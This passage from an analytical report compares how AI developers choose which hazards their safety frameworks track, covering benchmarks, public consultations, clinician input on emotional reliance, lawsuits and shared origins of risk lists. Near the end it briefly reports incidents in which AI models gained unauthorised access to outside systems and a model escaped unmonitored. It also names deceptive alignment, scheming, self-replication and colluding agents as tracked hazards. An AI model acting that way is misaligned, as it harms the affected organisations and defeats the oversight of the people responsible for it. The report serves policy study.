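For each hazard, the group defined which replies are unacceptable. A chatbot may explain suicide, for example, but may not encourage, enable or endorse it. Suppliers wrote 24,000 prompts, with 1,000 per hazard for practice and another 1,000 per hazard for the official test. Several AI models jointly judge the replies, and the tested system receives a grade from Poor to Excellent. The benchmark is good evidence that companies can measure many of the hazards their frameworks omit.

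Building the test also narrowed the list. The first version sends one prompt and judges one reply, so MLCommons left out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interaction, such as bias. Emotional dependence has no category for the same reason. Over-reliance is covered only in the category for specialised advice, where the judges check for a disclaimer but not for accuracy, so a chatbot could pass by attaching a warning to bad medical advice.

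Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have since started to fill this gap. Their paper *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* argues that existing benchmarks rarely capture the behaviour that matters most to users. Its concerns include over-reliance, loss of skills and emotional dependence.

### What companies asked the public

The Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public more influence over new technology, ran two large consultations with developers in 2023. Only the one with OpenAI asked people directly about hazards. OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them.

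The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a two-week exercise in June in which 1,000 people said what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". The participants matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. A website showed them two statements at a time, and they chose the one they preferred or added their own. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that nobody could act on, such as a call to give up AI altogether. That left 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants.

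The winning statement, from a participant, was that people should fully understand AI models, because over-reliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". The statement combines two ideas, so the vote can't show which one people liked. The organisers explored the question further at a meeting between OpenAI and six participants. One participant compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which had changed how people learn their way around, and worried that people would lose the ability to think critically.

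Participants wrote all of the top five statements. Citizens Foundation (2023) is only partly right to conclude that the public expanded the experts' agenda instead of just approving it. One of the five asks only that AI help people and not hurt them, and OpenAI had already discussed over-reliance in GPT-4's system card. People also cared more about how companies and governments handle risks than about any particular risk. The top three of 15 categories were oversight, understanding and governance. A survey like this therefore gives better evidence that people want outside control than it does about which hazards a company should add.

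The organisers still made a specific proposal to develop tests for over-reliance. For instance, researchers could compare how often people accept the same false statement from a chatbot and from a person. OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation but did not commit to a particular test. Its first framework, in December, did not include over-reliance.

In Anthropic's consultation on how a model should behave, around 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) then turned popular rules into a "constitution", a set of written principles for training a model. They grouped and rewrote the rules by hand, then trained a model on the result and tested it (*C3AI*, 2025).

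*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the public's version performed as well as Anthropic's own or better, but notes that the process involves a kind of majority rule. Majority rule is a problem for risk lists too, because a hazard that mostly affects a minority could lose every vote. Also, a rule for a chatbot doesn't oblige the company to measure a hazard or delay a release.

OpenAI's democratic-input grants had a similar focus, funding ten teams in 2023 to try out methods of public participation. OpenAI's list of projects includes one by Chatham House and vTaiwan that adapted a Taiwanese consultation method, and another about African creative work. According to CryptoRank's *OpenAI Establishes Collective Alignment Team to Harness Public Insights for AI Development*, the programme led to a new team in January 2024 to bring public views into the development and behaviour of OpenAI's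 models. The programme produced no new category in the company's framework.

### Clinicians and emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had supported the company's research over the previous few months. They wrote ideal answers, rated and analysed ChatGPT's replies, and gave general advice.

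OpenAI follows five steps in this work. It maps the types of harm, begins to measure them, asks outside experts to review its definitions, changes the model or product, and measures again. On this account, the clinicians joined at the third step, where they confirmed OpenAI's choice of subjects and helped define good and bad replies. Gryphon's specialists had similarly made an existing worry about biology more concrete for Anthropic.

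The company concentrated on three areas.

| Area | Weekly users who show signs of it | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Automated score, earlier GPT-5 and updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

According to The Decoder, 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time was about 1.2 million people. The percentages are uncertain because such conversations are rare and a detector that finds most of them will also flag some harmless ones. The scores come from deliberately difficult conversations, so they don't describe ordinary use. The clinicians' ratings may be more informative than OpenAI's automated scores, but clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

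OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. This differs from the over-reliance that ranked first in the 2023 survey, since someone can let a chatbot make every decision without feeling affection for it. A statement about people becoming too attached to chatbots as friends or partners was among the survey's five least popular. The survey is therefore an unlikely source for the new tests.

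OpenAI decided to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, but did not give them a category in its Preparedness Framework. It defined these hazards and publishes their test scores in a table of disallowed content, beside those for hate speech and sexual content involving minors.

That table has no minimum score for release. In the same update, the extremism score fell from 0.933 to 0.925. The change may be noise, but OpenAI published no rule for how large a drop would lead it to hold back a model.

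Although this work was outside the framework, OpenAI built these tests and retrained its model within months. By contrast, nuclear and radiological risk stayed on the framework's research list with no visible change in status.

### Deaths, lawsuits and other explanations

OpenAI was under heavy pressure when the clinicians advised it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, and the case received wide press coverage. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI admitted in a post that its systems had not always behaved as intended in sensitive situations. It named long conversations as one area where its safeguards needed strengthening.

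The lawsuit can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the company had announced work on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5, earlier that August. It had also researched emotional attachment before that. But newspapers had been reporting on users' delusions and crises for months before the launch, so the announcement too may have been a response to outside events.

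Most likely, OpenAI had already started the work, the deaths and lawsuits made it more urgent, and the clinicians shaped the details. The clinicians' influence on the definitions and tests is well documented. There is no public evidence that they asked OpenAI to add the hazard to the Preparedness Framework, so its absence there doesn't mean that the company rejected their advice.

### What has happened since

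The pressure grew in 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports that a court had combined several lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI was also developing tests that simulate extended conversations, a type of test that the first MLCommons benchmark had left for later versions.

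In May, OpenAI described a way for ChatGPT to recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. This applies to self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cyber. If it does, work on a hazard outside the framework will have improved safeguards for two of the framework's categories.

Child-safety groups mostly influenced policies and products. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Thorn, which both fight child sexual abuse, gave feedback on OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), as did two state attorneys general. The blueprint proposes changes to American child protection but doesn't alter OpenAI's list of tracked risks. In November the company released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with guidance for developers, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual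 abuse*.

On 18 August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which adds protections for users it believes are under 18. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) links the launch to a series of lawsuits over harm to young people. Harm to teenagers had led to a new product, but the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework followed a cyber incident, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day.

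Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, then tested the teen version of ChatGPT. On 8 October, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product had failed in five key areas. Later that month, OpenAI announced that it would restrict practical information about weapons for under-18s and publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The timing is weak evidence that the group's findings caused either decision, since OpenAI was also facing lawsuits and new laws. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in American states that year, 16 of which became law.

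### Are the criteria the problem?

Broad proposals tend to fail OpenAI's test of sudden or irremediable harm, because emotional dependence, discrimination and job losses usually build up gradually.

People also disagree about what counts as harm. The Frontier Model Forum gave cultural differences as a reason for leaving some risks out of frameworks, and that reason applies more to attachment to chatbots than to most other hazards. A lonely person may find a chatbot comforting, and even the clinicians didn't always agree on the best reply. But this argument doesn't apply to every hazard on the broader lists, since few people defend a chatbot that encourages suicide.

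A threshold for the model alone may also miss much of the danger. In an audit of four chatbots, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) notes that some safety comes from a model's training, but companies then build different systems from the same model. Parental controls, age checks and reminders to take a break all affect the risk without changing the model. Even so, OpenAI tests how its models respond to distressed or dependent users, and it could set a minimum score on those tests.

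Critics reply that the criteria themselves are the problem. The civil society groups made a version of this argument when they complained that the EU Code's third draft let providers choose which risks to investigate. Requiring hazards to be measurable favours those for which companies have already paid for tests, and requiring severe harm favours those with an obvious death toll. Meanwhile, companies hold most of the data that would show how much damage chatbots do. On this view, a hazard can stay off the list because nobody has studied it properly, and then receive less study because it isn't on the list.

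Developers answer that other policies cover these harms. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an account for the OECD, describes a broad assessment of risks before release and scorecards that help the company decide what to fix first. When it shortened its tracked list in 2025, OpenAI said it wanted a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Some outside graders, such as the Future of Life Institute, also score companies on current harms separately from safety frameworks.

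The developers are right that a hazard can receive serious attention without being on the list, as emotional reliance did. The harms of emotional reliance are also slow and personal, so they would fit poorly on a scale designed for weapons and cyberattacks. But the developers' answer doesn't address the objection about consequences, because OpenAI has published no promise to hold back a model that makes users more dependent or handles a crisis badly.

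Without changing the five criteria, OpenAI could, for example, commit not to release a model that scores clearly worse than its predecessor on these tests. Outsiders would still need better evidence of harm to argue for adding a hazard to the tracked list. The Community Safety Report could provide some of that evidence if OpenAI regularly includes figures on affected users and serious incidents and explains the methods behind them.

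## How alike developers' risk lists have become, and why

The seven developers compared here all leave discrimination, emotional dependence and job losses out of their voluntary frameworks. They agree less about which risks to include. The table shows each company's first and latest lists side by side.

| Company | First list | Latest list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: CBRN; early autonomy | July 2026: chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
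| OpenAI | December 2023: CBRN; cyber; persuasion; model autonomy, including AI research | April 2025: biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: biology; cyber; autonomy; machine-learning research | September 2025, revised April 2026: CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Meta | February 2025: cyber; chemical and biological | Unchanged in December 2025 |
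| Microsoft | February 2025: CBRN; cyber; advanced autonomy, including AI research | Unchanged in December 2025 |
| Amazon | February 2025: CBRN; cyber; automated AI research | Unchanged in December 2025 |
| xAI | August 2025, after a draft in February: malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Unchanged in December 2025 |

The latest lists for the last four companies come from METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and any of the four companies may have revised its framework in 2026.

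Anthropic's list has changed a great deal. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers help for people with basic technical training. The other covers a model that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The threshold for automated research extends to energy, robotics and weapons development, although for now Anthropic tests only AI research.

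Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer has a threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons. It has none for cyberattacks either, although METR counted "Cyber Operations" among the threats in version 2.2. Anthropic covers these risks in its compliance framework instead, because it wants the voluntary policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

In its version history, Anthropic (2026) attributes one recent change to readers, who had noticed that version 3.0's threshold for AI research could refer either to faster progress in AI or to more productive researchers. Five weeks later, version 3.1 specified faster progress. This is a well-documented case of feedback making a category more precise, though Anthropic does not name the readers.

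OpenAI may soon change its list too. In August it announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework and said the document no longer fitted the systems it was building, Constantin reported. Most of the framework dates from December 2023. But OpenAI was still using the same three categories in November, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, is about protections during research, internal use and release. The rewrite may therefore change when OpenAI applies safeguards more than which hazards it tracks, but that is a guess.

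### Measuring the similarity

The next table shows how many of the seven companies list each hazard. A company counts toward a category if it covers any part of it, so Google DeepMind's early entry on biology counts toward the chemical or biological category. The table excludes OpenAI's research categories.

| Hazard | First lists | Latest lists | Latest lists plus Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents for regulators |
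|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Nuclear or radiological weapons | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Cyberattacks | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| AI research automation | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy, misalignment or loss of control | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 1 | 1 | 3 |

We can measure similarity by counting how often two companies both list a hazard or both leave it out. Seven companies make 21 pairs, so six hazards give 126 comparisons. Two companies' lists matched in 82 of these (65%) when first published and in 80 (63%) in the latest versions, so the voluntary lists have not grown more alike.

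The first lists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI agree in 10 of 18 comparisons, and so do their latest lists. The three companies agree in all 18 if Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents for regulators are also counted. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI have also accepted the four risks in the EU Code, so the last column probably understates how similar the companies' commitments are.

The lists look similar partly because they leave out the same hazards, so this measure depends heavily on which hazards it includes. Adding four that none of the seven companies lists, such as discrimination, emotional dependence, job losses and environmental damage, would raise both percentages to just under 80% without any company changing its framework.

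Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI wrote their first lists after the other three companies had published theirs. If they borrowed categories, they did so before their first entries in the table, and a comparison of first and latest lists would miss it.

### What other comparisons have found

METR has compared developers' frameworks several times. Its August 2024 comparison covered only those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and its December 2025 comparison covers twelve. METR records whether each framework contains certain elements and quotes the relevant passages.

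Besides the most common threats, METR names three that only some companies assess: autonomous replication, advanced persuasion and deceptive alignment (in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own).

The frameworks differ more in what they require than in which hazards they list. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updates. Nine have capability thresholds (all but Cohere's, Naver's and NVIDIA's), and eight state conditions for halting development. A company can therefore list a hazard without defining a point at which it must act.

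The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar count, but this only weakly supports METR's result because both comparisons cover largely the same documents.

The grading by Stelling and colleagues is more independent, since most of its criteria came from other industries. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among the twelve would score 54%, three times the current median. The companies have evidently copied one another's risk categories much more thoroughly than their best practices. That makes sense, because adding a heading on cyberattacks is easy, whereas an external audit or a new committee costs money and gives someone else a say.

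All these comparisons leave out companies that have not published a framework. In December 2025, METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu as companies without one. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Companies that publish may resemble one another partly because they accepted this way of thinking about risk and others did not.

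### A framework from Shanghai

A framework from a different political system offers a partial check. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, from a group at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, sorts risks into four domains:

- misuse by malicious people
- loss of control, when a model tends to undermine human control
- accidents, when operators or models make mistakes in safety-critical infrastructure
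- systemic risks, when widespread AI does not fit existing social and economic institutions

The last two domains go well beyond most Western companies' frameworks, but AI45Lab's tests are closer to them. The tests cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, persuasion, scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and fraud by colluding AI agents. Google DeepMind's framework has a close equivalent for each of the first five, and OpenAI lists autonomous replication as a research category. Only the multi-agent fraud tests have no clear counterpart on the seven companies' lists.

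None of the seven tests directly measures accidents in infrastructure, and the test for fraud by AI agents covers only a small part of the systemic domain. AI45Lab started with a broader catalogue and had already accepted accidents and institutional problems as risks, but it still tested mostly the hazards that American and British developers test. This supports the view that the available tests limit developers' risk lists.

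The risk list from AI45Lab in Shanghai draws on the January 2025 International AI Safety Report, so it is not an independent discovery of the same dangers. AI45Lab defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, which is almost word for word the report's definition. The framework also uses the report's distinction between humans gradually giving up oversight and AI systems actively undermining it. The report left no comparably clear trace in OpenAI's list, so it may have had more influence on AI45Lab than on OpenAI.

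### Three documents from 2023

Besides consultation, the simplest explanation for the similarity is that the lists share a common origin. Three documents from 2023 named most of the current categories before any company other than Anthropic had published a framework.

| Date | Document | Weapons | Cyber | Human control | Also included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Paper on model evaluation for extreme risks | Acquiring or building weapons, with a bioweapon as an example | Yes | Deception; self-proliferation | Persuasion, political strategy, AI development, long-term planning, situational awareness |
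| July | Companies' commitments to the White House | Biological, chemical and radiological | Yes | Self-replication | Tool use and control of physical systems; bias and discrimination |
| October | Executive Order 14110 | All four CBRN threats | Yes | Evading human control through deception | Nothing further in its definition of dangerous models |

Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind led the May paper, whose 21 authors included OpenAI and Anthropic staff as well as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The paper proposed testing models for nine dangerous capabilities. Its list already covered nearly everything in the frameworks that followed, including AI research automation and persuasion.

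Six of the seven companies compared, all except xAI, made the July 2023 commitments to the White House. President Biden's executive order that October defined a class of powerful models by three dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks, but the three categories were already well established.

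The categories predate these documents, since outsiders had already tested GPT-4 for similar dangers. But the documents gave companies and governments a common vocabulary just before the first frameworks appeared, and the match is close enough that a common origin probably explains most of the similarity.

Outside input explains which hazards the companies considered better than it explains which ones they chose to track. All six companies told the White House that they would pay attention to bias and discrimination, but none included them in its framework. None made political strategy a separate category either. Most of the hazards they did include could plausibly cause mass casualties and could be tested for in some way.

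Developers' severity thresholds may have a common source in government planning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the UK's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. Companies looking for a recognised definition of a very large harm would have found similar figures in such documents.

The lists' common origin may itself reflect outside input, because outsiders helped write the May paper. Bengio worked at a university, and Christiano ran the organisation that had tested GPT-4. If the paper shaped the lists, outsiders had their greatest influence before the lists existed.

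### Copying between companies

Anthropic said in 2024 that it wanted its policy to be an example for other companies. The wording of later frameworks shows that some companies borrowed from others, though not always from Anthropic.

Microsoft's framework of February 2025 rates CBRN risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, the same four levels that OpenAI had used in 2023. In both frameworks, Medium covers a model that helps an existing expert develop a known threat, and Critical includes helping an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells products built on its models, so its staff had good reason to know OpenAI's framework well.

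Amazon calls its limits "Critical Capability Thresholds", which sounds like a blend of Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" and Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds". Amazon may have borrowed from both, but a few shared words are weaker evidence of borrowing than Microsoft's whole scale.

METR may have made it easier for developers to borrow risk categories from each other. Its August 2024 survey summarised the common elements of the first three frameworks and quoted from them, six months before the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul. A company with no framework could use the survey almost as a template. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could use its November brief, which recommended the CBRN and cyber categories, in the same way. In both cases, an outside body could have passed one company's categories on to another without proposing any of its own.

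### Staff and funders

People who move between organisations take their threat models with them. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US government's institute in 2024. Jade Leung, who worked at OpenAI when she co-wrote the May 2023 paper, later became chief technology officer of the British institute.

These moves plausibly explain how the same ideas reached companies, evaluators and governments, but they don't show which way the ideas travelled or whether any of these people asked for a particular risk category.

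The evidence that funding shaped the lists is weaker still. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and later supported SecureBio, GovAI and work at RAND. It has long been interested in global catastrophes, so its grants probably helped produce more specialists in engineered pandemics than in hazards such as discrimination by chatbots. That would affect which hazards had good tests by the time companies wrote their lists. There is no public evidence that the foundation asked a developer to track any particular hazard.

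### Laws and incidents

The law best explains why Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have recently come to list similar risks. Without their documents for regulators, Anthropic and OpenAI would both omit manipulation and nuclear weapons, Anthropic would have no cyber category, and OpenAI would still treat most loss-of-control risks as a subject for research.

But according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, California's and New York's laws and the EU's rules built on companies' own voluntary frameworks. Companies then wrote new lists to comply. European officials and the experts who drafted the Code still made a difference by requiring developers to track manipulation, which most had not been doing. For weapons and cyberattacks, the legal lists mostly made it harder for companies to reverse a choice they had already made.

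In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law with duties in four risk categories, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. If legislators adopted it, Anthropic would again be following a list it had helped to write.

Incidents are a poor explanation for the lists in force because they were disclosed after those lists took effect. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 8 July, and the latest versions from Google and OpenAI are older.

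The incidents changed safeguards much faster than risk lists. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reported that OpenAI then required monitoring for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as Sol, and that this uses about 20% more computing. The new system samples every token (a word or part of a word) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI also cited the break-in as a reason to rewrite its framework, so incidents may influence the next list more than they did the current one.

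### What agreement is worth

Seven companies list the same hazards, but they read the same documents, hired from one another and consulted many of the same specialists. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that those hazards matter most than it would be if they had studied AI separately. Seven matching entries may amount to only one or two independent judgments.

A shared judgment can still be right. OpenAI listed cyberattacks in 2023, when its models were poor at hacking, and Astra's abilities later showed that the concern was justified. The break-ins made the old worry about models acting outside their developers' control much more concrete. In both cases, the evidence is what the models did, so it would be just as good if only one company had listed the hazard.

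Shared blind spots are harder to detect, because companies rarely search systematically for hazards outside their lists. None of the three documents from 2023 named emotional dependence on chatbots, and none of the seven companies lists it now. This is a serious blind spot if a framework is meant to cover the main ways chatbots could injure people, but a reasonable omission if it is meant to cover only sudden catastrophes.

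Agreement on a category is also weak evidence of what a company will do. Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague to predict companies' decisions. Even clear commitments can differ, as those on AI research automation do. OpenAI requires safeguards at its Critical threshold, while Anthropic sets out protections that the whole industry should have at Anthropic's threshold but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.
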